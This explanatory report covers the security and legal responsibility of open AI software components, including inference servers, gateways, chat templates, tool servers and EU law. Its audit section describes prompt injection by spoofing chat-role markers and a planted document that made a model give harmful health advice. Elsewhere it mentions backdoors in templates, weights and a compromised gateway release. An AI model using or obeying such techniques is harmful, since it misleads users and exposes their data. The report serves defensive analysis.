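# Security and trust in open AI software that nobody independent has reviewed

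## What is being trusted when someone adopts an open AI component?

Much of the software that runs artificial intelligence is free to download. Companies, universities and volunteers publish code libraries, finished models and technical standards on public sites, usually under a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use and disclaims warranty. Here, a component is any openly released part of an AI system, from a code library to a model file. Maintainers are the people who decide what goes into an open-source project and publish its releases. A downstream user is a person or organisation that builds on or runs what others have made.

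Publishing source code lets outsiders search it for mistakes and sabotage, which they can rarely do with a product released only in finished form. But the download page seldom shows whether any outsider has searched it. Some AI components are also harder to check, because they are files that people can download in full but cannot usefully read.

### A chatbot on a company's own machines

Suppose a company wants to run a chatbot on its own machines to answer employees' questions about internal documents. It might do this to keep the questions and documents in house, or to save money. *Thomson* (2026) describes an in-house system that has served more than 40 million requests since April 2026, and puts the saving on one model, GLM-5.2, at 19.7% compared with outside providers. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning its developers publish its weights, the learned numbers that determine what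 it does. The company writes a web page and some connecting code, and takes nearly everything else from other people.

Running an open model first requires an inference program, which loads the weights, accepts requests over the network and computes the replies. A common choice is vLLM. *Why vLLM is the best choice for AI inference today* (Nar, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a library of open-source code that a community maintains. The maintainers leave a good deal of the security work to the operator. Their public *Security* guide says that traffic between machines in a multi-machine setup is insecure by default, and that the option to require an API key (a long password for programs) protects only some of the server's addresses. Anyone who can reach the server can use the others without a key, including one that runs the model and one that updates its weights, so the maintainers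 recommend putting a separate proxy in front of the server to block them. A company that only installed the program and set a key would be relying on protection it does not have.

The model comes from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people upload and download models. *A (Security) Primer for Open Source AI* calls a model repository a "trust bundle", since one download can hold documentation, configuration, executable code and weights. It usually also holds a chat template. A language model only continues text, so the template turns a conversation into a single sequence of text. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, it takes a list of messages, each with a role such as user or assistant, and joins them with markers that show who is speaking. Two chat models that share a base model can expect different markers, and using the wrong ones makes the output drastically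 worse, so the template has to be distributed with the model. The template is also a small program, and *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out that vLLM and several rival inference engines run it before the model does any work.

The company also pays for access to commercial models for harder questions, and it puts a gateway between the chatbot and all the models, local and remote. LiteLLM is an open-source library that can serve as this gateway. It offers one interface to more than 100 models, and in the examples in LiteLLM's *Getting Started* the operator gives it an API key for each provider. *LLMoxie* (2026), a real system for scientific software development, supports this pairing, with vLLM on an institution's own computers behind a LiteLLM gateway.

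Encryption between an application and a gateway usually ends at the gateway, so the gateway can read prompts, tool calls, credentials and responses. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) adds that a malicious gateway could substitute a cheaper model, or alter a response, and still return what looks like a normal reply. The company in the example runs its own gateway, so the outsiders it has to trust are the people who wrote and packaged the code.

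To search the documents, the chatbot needs a tool server, a program that offers the model actions it can request, such as querying a database or sending an email. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside systems, and Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* puts the number of community-built servers in the thousands. Each server supplies its own tool descriptions, which can include hints about whether a tool can destroy data. A post on the protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), discusses how useful such hints are when a client cannot trust them.

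The last borrowed part is a safety filter, which checks what goes into the model or comes out of it. The filter may also be a model. The one in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) is a 30-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Qwen3, and it runs on vLLM. If the company copies that design, the filter raises the same doubts as the chatbot, and a flaw in the inference program can affect both.

An employee's question therefore passes through the gateway and the filter to the inference program, which applies the template and runs the model. The model may call the tool server, and the answer returns by the same route. Most of this software is new and changes quickly. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes the typical failures as mundane, such as an inference server that its operator left without a password, or a web server that serves a configuration file containing API keys to any visitor.

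### What people can read and what they cannot

These parts cannot all be examined in the same way. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) divides them into symbolic and trained artifacts. A symbolic artifact, such as program code, a chat template or a configuration file, specifies behaviour through explicit logic written by a person or a machine. An inspector can work out what it does by examining its contents or regenerating it from source. A trained artifact encodes behaviour in learned parameters, which result from data, an optimisation process and some chance. Nobody can infer its behaviour from inspection alone. Model weights are the main example, but the category also includes models derived from other models, such as quantized versions, which store the same numbers at lower precision so that they fit on cheaper hardware.

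The difficulty with weights is therefore interpreting them. The company can read every one of the several billion numbers in the file, but it has no way to establish from them that "this model never invents a policy that the documents do not contain". Running the model tests only the inputs somebody thought to try.

A user can check that a weight file matches the published one as easily as with any other file, but the check doesn't show how the file was made. Cesarano and Monperrus add that people can compare, audit and hash-verify symbolic artifacts but not trained ones, which is too strong a claim about hash verification, and they qualify it later in the paper. Two training runs with the same procedure on the same machines give different weights, so an outsider who repeated the training could not expect to get the same file, and a mismatch would prove nothing.

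The division is also less clear in a working system. The company's standing instructions to its chatbot are a few lines of plain English, but whether the chatbot follows them depends on the weights.

### How much code comes along

Even the readable part is larger than it looks from the list of five borrowed pieces. Cesarano and Monperrus measured it for a full AI operation. They listed the jobs involved, from collecting data through training to serving users, and used a language model to help find candidate open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, documented its use in production. That left 48 projects, each pinned to one released version.

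| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Projects in the reference stack | 48 |
| Direct dependencies (packages the projects declare that they use) | 4,664 |
| Packages after following dependencies of dependencies to the end | 11,508 |
| Lines of code in the 48 projects | 82.6 million |
| Further lines in the packages behind them | 309 million |
| Total | about 392 million |

An operator who chooses a project also brings in code they did not choose, nearly four lines for every line in the project itself. Cesarano and Monperrus recount how attackers exploited this early in 2026. A compromised dependency in the automated system that builds and publishes LiteLLM let the attackers release a backdoored version of the gateway, which copied out cloud credentials and other secrets. (A backdoor is a behaviour planted in code or weights that appears only when a secret trigger is present; security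 reporters also use the word more loosely, as here, for any hidden malicious code.) Even a company that chose LiteLLM with care would have had no part in choosing that dependency.

The 392 million lines include more than the chatbot uses. Some of the software is for collecting data and training models, which the company leaves to others, and 51 million of the 82.6 million directly chosen lines are shared infrastructure, the category that covers containers and monitoring. Much of any package also never runs in a given installation. In other respects the count is too low, because Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace the indirect dependencies of C and C++ components, and the links leave out software that programs call only while running, such as graphics drivers. It seems safest to treat the figure as an order of magnitude for a whole AI operation's exposure, not as a count of flaws. If the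 chatbot used only a hundredth of the total, that would still be about four million lines, or some four years of full-time work for someone reviewing 500 lines an hour.

### Four questions in one

When the company's security officer asks "can we trust it?", the question has at least four parts:

1. Are these the bytes that the author released?
2. Is the code free of exploitable flaws?
3. Is the author honest?
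4. Does the model behave as claimed?

Official definitions also combine some of these questions. The *System Assurance* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term as justified confidence that a system "functions as intended and is free of exploitable vulnerabilities", whether deliberate or accidental. That is a reasonable goal, but the evidence for its parts comes from different places, and a component can have a good answer to one of the four questions and a bad answer to another.

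The easiest of these questions to answer is whether the file is the one its author published, and the same tools work for code and weights. A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a standard calculation produces from a file. Under the definition in NIST's *message digest* entry, changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string. A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a certain key or identity approved that exact file. If the company downloads a stranger's copy of a model and its hash matches the one the developer published, the copy is identical to the developer's. The model may still be harmful. *A (Security) Primer for Open Source AI* observes that a signed artifact can contain an intentionally backdoored model.

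A component can have flaws even if nobody intended harm. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in design, implementation, integration or operation that somebody can exploit or accidentally trigger. A CVE is a public identifier for one known vulnerability in a product. According to OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* entry, it lets professionals be sure they are discussing the same issue.

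vLLM has one, CVE-2025-46570, that shows how innocent the origin can be. To save work, the program reuses earlier computation when two requests begin with the same text, and so the first word of the reply arrives sooner. Somebody who shares the server can send a guess, time the reply and learn whether another user has already sent that text. According to the maintainers, researchers could tell the two cases apart almost perfectly with a shared opening of just eight tokens, which is a handful of words. The honest authors of a useful shortcut had opened a leak. The maintainers now offer a setting that separates users from one another, and the operator has to turn it on.

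Someone who adopts an open AI component trusts that its developers are honest, which the files themselves don't record. The difference between readable and trained artifacts matters most here. A reader may find something a dishonest maintainer planted in code, though a skilled author can disguise it as a mistake, but reading a model's weights does not expose what a dishonest developer trained into them.

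Claims about a component's behaviour can be wrong even when everybody is honest. The developers of a safety filter may report in good faith that it did well on their own tests, and it may still do worse on the questions that the company's employees ask. The company may also have changed the component that a claim describes. Cesarano and Monperrus note that quantizing a model can measurably reduce its accuracy on some tasks while the file keeps the original model's name. A filter that blocks or rewrites answers can also make the chatbot behave quite differently from the model that its developers tested without the filter.

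The company itself must also decide how much authority to grant the model, and examining the components will not settle that question. A model that loads safely and behaves well can still do damage if the company connects it to a tool server with permission to delete records.

### Independent review and assurance

An independent review is a security examination by people who neither wrote the component nor answer to those who did. OSTIF, a fund that organises audits of open-source software, published one in 2026 for ExecuTorch, which runs models on phones and other small devices. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits did the work in January and February with full access to the source code, concentrating on how the program reads model files, manages memory and checks the data it loads. Such a review can find exploitable flaws in the version examined, but it provides little evidence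 about whether any particular model that ExecuTorch loads will behave as its developer claims. Reviews also differ greatly in depth. Korczynski and Korczynski audited 25 open AI projects without first coordinating with the maintainers, and spent four hours manually reviewing each project's code.

A review can contribute to assurance, which NIST defines as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. NIST notes that assurance is typically relative to specific claims and comes from methods that generate credible evidence. Somebody could check the claim that "this release of the gateway contains only what its public source code contains", whereas "the gateway is secure" is too vague for any evidence to support.

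People can easily trust a component without evidence that it is secure. For example, Anthropic explains how to connect its coding tool Claude Code to third-party gateway products, and states on the same page that it does not endorse, maintain or audit them. A company that misses this statement might reasonably suppose from the instructions that someone at Anthropic has checked the gateways.

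## What does a permissive licence promise, and who is responsible if the component fails?

Most open components come with a stronger disclaimer than Anthropic's disclaimer about gateway products. The MIT licence is 171 words long, according to *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016), a commentary for programmers. It lets anyone who obtains a copy of the software use, change, publish or sell it free of charge, provided that the copyright notice and the licence text stay with it. The licence also disclaims the authors' responsibility for the software. The standard text, Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License*, provides the software "AS IS", "WITHOUT WARRANTY OF ANY KIND".

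The licence names some of the warranties it excludes. Merchantability is a promise that goods are good enough for their ordinary use, which the law in many places adds to a sale even if the seller never mentions it. Fitness for a particular purpose is a similar promise that the goods will meet a need the buyer has explained. Noninfringement means that the software does not violate anyone else's rights. The licence also excludes the authors and copyright holders from liability for any claim or damages, whether for breach of contract, a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence) or anything else. DeVault (2022), in *Free software licenses explained*, explains "as is" as meaning in whatever condition you found it, and notes that nearly all free and open-source licences carry such a disclaimer.

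The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* also grants patent rights, but its disclaimers have much the same effect. It leaves users solely responsible for deciding whether the software suits them. Anyone who redistributes the software may sell a warranty for it, but only on their own behalf, and they must protect the original contributors from any resulting claims.

Neither licence has a clause about security review, maintenance or fixes. A library that three firms have audited can carry the same licence text as one that nobody but its author has read. The maintainers do not promise to read vulnerability reports or to keep the project going. Both licences do let downstream users hire an auditor, repair the code and keep using the repaired version without further permission. The owner of a closed product can usually forbid this.

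The disclaimers also have legal limits. The Apache licence, as reprinted in the manual for a Canon office copier, excludes liability for damages "unless required by applicable law (such as deliberate and grossly negligent acts)". The MIT licence has no such exception, but a private licence cannot override mandatory law. German law, for instance, does not let people exclude liability in advance for harm they cause intentionally. A licence is also an arrangement between authors and the people who copy their software. Someone who buys a finished product containing the library may never have seen the licence, and what they can claim depends mostly on legislation.

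### Who has duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network. Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The Act applies to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so maintainers who do not make money from open-source software have none of the manufacturer's duties, and neither do people who only contribute code to someone else's project.

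Commercial activity is harder to define, since many volunteer projects take in some money. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, give as possible signs support fees that go beyond recovering costs and donations that exceed the cost of the software. The guidance that the European Commission published on 27 July 2026 is more lenient. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a donation link does not show an intention to profit even where donations exceed costs, and an option to buy support separately does not put the software on the market. Under the guidance, an individual who offers a free version alongside a paid one has no duties for the free version, while a company that does the same has the lighter duties of a steward, described below. The guidance is not binding, so a court could reject an interpretation that a maintainer has relied on.

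The company with the in-house chatbot is not a manufacturer under the Act as long as it does not supply the system to anyone else. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that a web application used only through a browser is generally not a product.

The Act's definitions do not settle whether open weights count as software, or as open-source software. The Act defines software as computer code, and free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared under a suitable licence. Weights are not source code in the ordinary sense, and developers often withhold the training data and code used to produce them. A regulator might treat a weight file as part of a software product but still deny it the open-source treatment, or might decide that the file on its own is not software.

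### The open-source steward

The legislators also created a role between volunteer and manufacturer, the open-source software steward. A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use and ensures their viability. Foundations are the obvious candidates and companies can also qualify, but OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* points out that an individual cannot. An organisation's role is determined separately for each project. OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* notes that one organisation can be the steward of a community version and the manufacturer of the paid version, and that some projects have neither a steward nor a manufacturer.

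A steward must write down and follow a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. It must cooperate with the authorities that supervise products on the market. To the extent that it takes part in development, it must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and it must also report severe incidents on the systems it provides for development. Authorities can order a steward to correct its failings but cannot fine it. None of these duties requires a steward to review the code or have someone else review it.

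GitHub's *Partnering with EU policymakers to ensure the Cyber Resilience Act works* (2023) warned that earlier drafts of the law might treat package managers, the services that deliver code libraries to developers, as distributors with duties of their own. The final text includes a recital under which merely hosting software on an open repository does not count as making it available on the market. The same reasoning would seem to cover a model hub that only hosts files.

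### What a firm owes for the components it ships

A manufacturer must exercise due diligence when it builds other people's components into its product, including free ones that nobody has placed on the market. The recitals suggest one or more of the following: checking whether the component has the CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements; reviewing its security update history; searching public vulnerability databases; or running additional security tests.

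This is a modest standard. Stewards may not use the CE marking, so a manufacturer can't rely on that check for a foundation's free library. The update history and the vulnerability databases show how much attention a project has received, which is only loosely related to the quality of its code. A library that nobody has examined has no vulnerabilities listed in any database. Tests would be more informative, but the level of diligence depends on the risk, and a manufacturer could reasonably argue that a minor component doesn't need them. For a weight file, the first three checks provide no evidence about how the model behaves.

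The manufacturer's later duties are heavier. It must handle vulnerabilities in the whole product, including its components, for at least five years, or for the expected period of use if that is shorter. If a volunteer abandons a library in the second year, the manufacturer becomes responsible for repairing it. When the manufacturer finds a flaw in a component, it must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the Commission's guidance, the manufacturer doesn't have to report the flaw if the component no longer has a maintainer.

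The manufacturer must also draw up a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what the product contains, covering "at the very least the top-level dependencies". That minimum could leave out many packages. In the reference stack that Cesarano and Monperrus measured, only about 40% of packages were direct dependencies.

The CE marking usually does not mean that an outsider has inspected the product, because most manufacturers are allowed to assess their own products. The Act sets stricter procedures for certain categories of "important" products, and some of these procedures require an outside body. But manufacturers of open-source software in those categories can still assess their own products if they publish the technical documentation.

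One provision of the Act could produce more independent evidence. It allows, but does not require, the Commission to set up voluntary security attestation programmes, in which developers, users or other third parties assess an open-source component against some or all of the Act's requirements. A manufacturer or public body that depends on a library could start and pay for such an assessment.

Most of the Act does not yet apply. Its main duties, including due diligence, begin on 11 December 2027. The duty to report started on 11 September 2026 and covers products already on sale by then. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer must report a flaw in a third-party component only when attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's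 own product.

Sources disagree about whether anyone besides manufacturers must already report. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, from the government cybersecurity centre NCSC Ireland, says that "All entities must now report", but the article in force is addressed to manufacturers. The stewards' duties come from a separate article that is not on the list of early provisions, and *Art. 24 CRA*, from the law firm Hannes Snellman, dates that article to December 2027. That seems the better reading of the Act's wording.

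### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

A person who wants compensation needs a different law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A 1985 directive still governs older products.

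The new directive explicitly defines software as a product, and its recitals, which Lexaris reproduces, add that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Liability does not depend on fault, so the injured person has to prove only that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A contract cannot exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person, so an "as is" clause is no defence for a manufacturer that falls under the directive.

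The EU's Product Liability Directive does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. According to the recitals collected in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, this exclusion is meant to avoid hampering innovation and research. A manufacturer that chooses to build such software into its own product is still liable for damage caused by a defect in that component.

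The directive also allows claims only by natural persons, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that is not used professionally. A company that lost its cloud credentials to the backdoored release of LiteLLM would therefore have to rely on a contract or on ordinary national liability law. If it sued the maintainers, they could invoke the liability disclaimer in the licence it had accepted.

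### The AI Act, and the United States

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, as adopted in 2024, has a separate exemption for AI systems released under free and open-source licences. It doesn't cover systems that are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the transparency rules. Those rules cover systems that interact directly with people, so the Act would often still apply to a published chatbot.

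A further exemption covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It applies if the licence allows people to use, modify and redistribute the model, and if the developer publishes the weights and information about the architecture and use. The developer then need not prepare the technical documentation that others must prepare for regulators and for companies building on their models. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and protect them against attack. Under the recitals, the open-source exemptions also do not cover components that the provider monetises.

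Downstream users may be worse off under the exemption because it removes documentation of how the developer trained and tested the model. Nobody can recover that information from the weights.

The Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA* gives the current timetable for the AI Act. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due in August 2026 and August 2027. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act requirements will generally also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

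The United States has no general counterpart to these duties. Nearly every state has adopted a commercial code that normally lets a seller of goods exclude implied warranties with the words "as is". The federal government has put pressure on software suppliers mainly through its purchasing. In 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to collect statements from their software suppliers about secure development practices, but it withdrew the requirement in January 2026 and left the decision to each agency.

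### One failure, followed through

Suppose a volunteer writes a library that extracts text from documents and publishes it under the MIT licence. A foundation hosts the project, runs its release system and helps to steer it. In 2028 a firm builds the library into a desktop assistant and sells the assistant to households in the EU. A customer opens a malicious file, a flaw in the library lets an attacker's code run, and the customer loses their family photographs.

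| Party | Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act | Liability to the customer under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | None | None, since the supply is not commercial |
| Foundation | Security policy, cooperation with authorities, some reporting; no fines | None, on the same condition |
| Firm | Due diligence, security updates, reporting, support for the whole product | Liable, including for the library |

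The customer sues the firm. The directive covers the destruction of data that is personal in the everyday sense, such as photographs. The customer has to show that the assistant was less safe than a person is entitled to expect. This is much easier if a public database already listed the flaw when the firm shipped the product. The Cyber Resilience Act forbids selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The firm may try to rebut that presumption.

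Blaming the attacker would not help the firm, since a third party's act does not reduce its liability. The firm could argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. But that is hard to argue about source code that anyone could inspect, and member states may abolish the defence in some cases.

The Product Liability Directive gives the firm no claim against the volunteer for what it paid, because it allows such claims only against others who are liable under the directive, and the volunteer is not. The firm also accepted the MIT licence's disclaimer of liability when it copied the library. It might still have a case under national law if the volunteer planted the flaw deliberately. The customer, who accepted no licence, could in principle sue the volunteer for negligence, because the directive leaves national fault-based law in place.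 But the customer would then have to prove fault, and has an easier claim against the firm, which has more money.

The foundation's position towards the customer is much the same as the volunteer's. If the foundation had known that attackers were exploiting the library and had failed to report this, the authorities could order it to improve its procedures but could not fine it.

The result would change if the volunteer set up a small company and sold the library. That company would be the manufacturer of a defective component, and the customer could sue both it and the firm. The directive expressly allows a small software company to sign a contract in which the firm gives up its right to reimbursement, but the customer could still sue the company.

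If the customer were a dental practice that lost its patient records, it would have no claim under the directive and would have to rely on its contract with the firm.

### Should somebody upstream have to answer?

Some maintainers object to duties of this kind by saying "I am not a supplier". Unlike a supplier, a volunteer who posts a library hasn't agreed on a price, doesn't know who uses it and can't turn users away. The volunteer may learn that a bank depends on the library only when the bank's security team sends a questionnaire. These maintainers argue that the phrase "software supply chain" wrongly implies a business relationship, which the licence expressly disclaims, and that a firm that wants a warranty can pay somebody to provide one.

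Maintainers also make the practical argument that they can avoid a duty by ceasing to publish, and the public then loses the component. A mailing-list discussion from December 2024, *Maintainer considering removing project due to CRA obligations and uncertainty*, concerned such a case, and one participant hoped that people would be able to tell clearly whether they were stewards. The Commission's final guidance, which came a year and a half later, answers part of that complaint. The discussion is evidence of real worry, but one maintainer's deliberation does not show that many projects disappeared.

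Those who want more responsibility upstream point to how widely this code is used. *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem*, although critical of drafts of the Act, notes that open source makes up most of the code in most commercial products. If only the final sellers are responsible, hundreds of firms may each have to check the same library, and many will do it badly. A repair in the original project reaches all of them. Users can add that "volunteer" poorly describes many AI projects, which large companies give away for commercial reasons.

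The maintainers have the stronger argument about individuals, because making an unpaid author liable would not give that author the time or money to review anything. Their argument is weaker when a company publishes a free component to attract customers to its paid services, and the Act's recitals treat some of those arrangements as commercial. The steward role is an untested compromise for organisations that fall between unpaid individuals and such companies. heise's *Cyber Resilience Act* reported that it was unclear what the new role means in practice and exactly which duties come with it.

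The EU has largely put responsibility on whoever sells the finished product. This helps a household that buys an assistant from a firm, but it does little for a company that downloads a gateway, an inference program and a model and assembles them itself, because that company has no seller to hold responsible. Unless it buys support or a warranty, it must check the components itself and bear most of its own losses.

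## Has anyone reviewed the open AI code that people depend on?

A company that has to check its own components may hope that other users have already done the work. The best-known statement of this hope is from Eric Raymond, a programmer who wrote about how volunteers built the Linux operating system. He wrote "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his book *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. He named the idea Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Torvalds made a more careful claim, telling Raymond that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is the harder part.

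Users notice and report ordinary bugs because the program crashes or gives a wrong answer. A security flaw usually causes no trouble until an attacker uses it, so somebody has to look for it. That person must know the programming language and how attackers work. They also need a reason to read the code, and most people download a library so that they don't have to think about how it works. If they find a flaw, they need a way to report it to a maintainer who will fix it.

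### The arithmetic of many eyes

Suppose that a component has *n* users, and that each has the same small probability *p* of finding and reporting a particular flaw, independently of the others. One user misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability that at least one user finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1,000 users each have a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 63%. If each has only a 0.01% chance, the overall chance drops to about 10%. When each user's chance is small, the overall chance depends almost entirely on the expected number of finders, which is the number of users times each user's chance. If each user is a tenth as likely to find the flaw, ten times as many users are needed to keep the overall chance about the same.

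Popularity can make users less likely to review code. Someone who sees that a library has 100,000 users may reasonably guess that others have checked it and skip the check, but those others may be making the same guess. Suppose a project grows from 1,000 to 10,000 users while each user's chance of finding a given flaw falls from 0.1% to 0.005%. The chance that at least one user finds it then falls from 63% to 39%.

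The formula also overestimates how independent readers are. They tend to run the same free scanning tools and look at the same prominent files, so they miss the same things. But ten serious reviewers who each have a 10% chance of finding the flaw would together find it about 65% of the time, slightly better than the thousand casual users in the first example. The number of downloads is therefore a poor guide to how well people have examined a component.

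Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library used by a large share of the world's web servers. It let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory, and it remained in public code for about two years before researchers found it in 2014.

Defenders of openness can point to the xz backdoor of 2024. Somebody spent more than two years earning the trust of the project behind xz, a compression tool, and then planted code that would have given them access to many Linux machines. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second too long, traced the delay to xz, and reported the backdoor before it reached the stable releases of the major Linux distributions. Open source code made the tracing much easier, but he started looking because of a slow login. The attacker had hidden most of the malicious code in test files that nobody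 had much reason to read.

### The audit of 25 AI projects

The broadest direct check of open AI code began in late 2024. Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security work, paid for an audit of 25 projects, which the security firm Ada Logics carried out with support from OSTIF. The auditors, Korczynski and Korczynski, chose projects for their popularity, GitHub activity and relevance to building AI systems. The projects included the application framework LangChain, Hugging Face's Transformers library, and llama.cpp and Ollama, which run models on a user's own machine. Their popularity ranged from about 1,900 GitHub stars, which are roughly bookmarks, to 172,000 for AutoGPT.

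The auditors examined how each project was run and what vulnerabilities it had disclosed before, then manually reviewed its code for four hours.

| Finding | Projects out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Ran no static security analysis | 19 |
| Had dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 20 |
| Had no automatic dependency updater | 14 |
| Had no security policy | 16 |
| Had no CVE in the previous two years | 12 |
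| Reviewed every change consistently | 0 |
| Verified signatures, checksums or provenance | 0 |

Static analysis means running a tool that searches source code for dangerous patterns. Five projects used it to some extent, and only one ran it on every change. A security policy tells outsiders how to report a flaw privately. Without one, a user who finds a flaw may not know whom to tell, which reduces *p* in the formula, as not looking would.

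The auditors' standard for code changes was approval by two maintainers who had not worked on the change. That is strict, and a project with one maintainer cannot meet it. But many of the projects also merged changes that nobody had reviewed.

The dependency figures can overstate the risk. Five projects had 100 or more vulnerable dependencies, but in a few projects most of these were in example code that users would be unlikely to put into production. A vulnerable package is also harmless if the program never calls the vulnerable part. AI projects are not unusually bad at managing dependencies. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) found that 85.5% of 3,248 research-software repositories had no automatic updater, compared with 56% of the audited AI projects. But some AI projects are difficult to check even at a basic level because they have no file listing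 the packages they need. This was true of 22 of the 52 language-model repositories in the sample for *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025).

The manual review found 10 flaws specific to AI, or about one for every ten hours of reading. Several allowed prompt injection, in which an attacker's text becomes an instruction to the model. One application joined messages with markers, as a chat template does, but did not remove those markers from users' input. An attacker could type the marker that ends a user's message, then the marker that begins a more privileged system instruction, and then their own instruction.

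Two other flaws involved data that the applications fetched from remote sources, for training or for the model to read. The applications did not check that it was the data they expected, so anyone who took over the server it came from could replace it with something harmful.

Another application let people upload documents and ask questions about them. The auditors planted a malicious file among the documents and got the model to give harmful health recommendations and to leave out other parts of the material. They could not point to a line of code that caused this, and they knew of no available mechanism that would prevent it. Even a thorough reader of the source code could miss such a flaw, because it comes from what the application is for.

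The most productive part of the audit was fuzzing, which means automatically feeding a program large numbers of odd or malformed inputs to see what breaks. Two projects had fuzz tests but did not run them continuously. Another had none and was written in a language that does not protect programs against memory errors. The auditors added fuzz tests to that project and connected it to OSS-Fuzz, a free service that runs such tests continuously. The tests have since found nearly 50 bugs, at least 10 of them relevant to security. The project's users had not found these bugs, or at least had not got them fixed. Openness did help, though, because the auditors could start without asking anyone for access.

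### What a clean record means

Thirteen of the 25 projects had disclosed CVEs in the previous two years. The auditors searched the other 12 for signs of earlier security work and found none.

This is probably the most useful result for downstream users, because it undermines the common practice of choosing the library with the fewest known vulnerabilities. That library may be the one that nobody has examined. A list of old, repaired flaws at least shows that someone checked the code and someone fixed the problems found.

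The auditors' search may have been incomplete. The safetensors library, which is on their list, had received a public audit in 2023. Korczynski and Korczynski do not say which projects were in which group, but if safetensors was among the 12, they overlooked that audit.

A much larger study also suggests that CVE records leave out a lot. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, trained a classifier to find security discussions about AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub. It flagged about 312,000, and only 320 of the discussions in the final collection were linked to a CVE, roughly one in a thousand. The number of discussions is not a count of vulnerabilities, because the researchers used a broad definition of security that included crashes and incompatible software, many discussions may concern the same problem, and 13.3% of the posts they checked by hand were not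 about security. Still, the gap is so large that these limitations are unlikely to explain all of it.

The 25-project audit covered popular projects, and less popular code may be in better or worse condition. Four hours is very little for a large codebase, and the auditors concentrated on critical and AI-specific flaws, so their count is a minimum. They did not say which project each flaw was in. This protected users during repairs, but someone who runs Ollama or LangChain cannot tell from the results whether a given flaw was in their software.

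### Have things improved since the audit?

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the audit, so it is hard to say how the same 25 projects would do now. Later studies measured parts of the problem in other projects, and their findings are mixed.

The best evidence on how often code review happens is fairly encouraging. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined 2,135 repositories from prominent AI developers, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. In both periods, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of merged changes with no detectable use of AI. This is compatible with the earlier audit, which recommended two approvals for every change. These reviews aren't independent, since the reviewers are mostly colleagues on the same project.

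However, the reviews seem to be getting thinner. For the same kind of change, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate, and to 36% for changes with signs of AI use. The regular contributors in the study submitted nearly three times as much code as before, so reviewers are likely struggling to keep up, though the code might also need fewer comments.

Bodkin and colleagues also looked separately at 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a quarter, usually a sign of automation. By 2026, people reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' changes, down from about 50%, while the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%.

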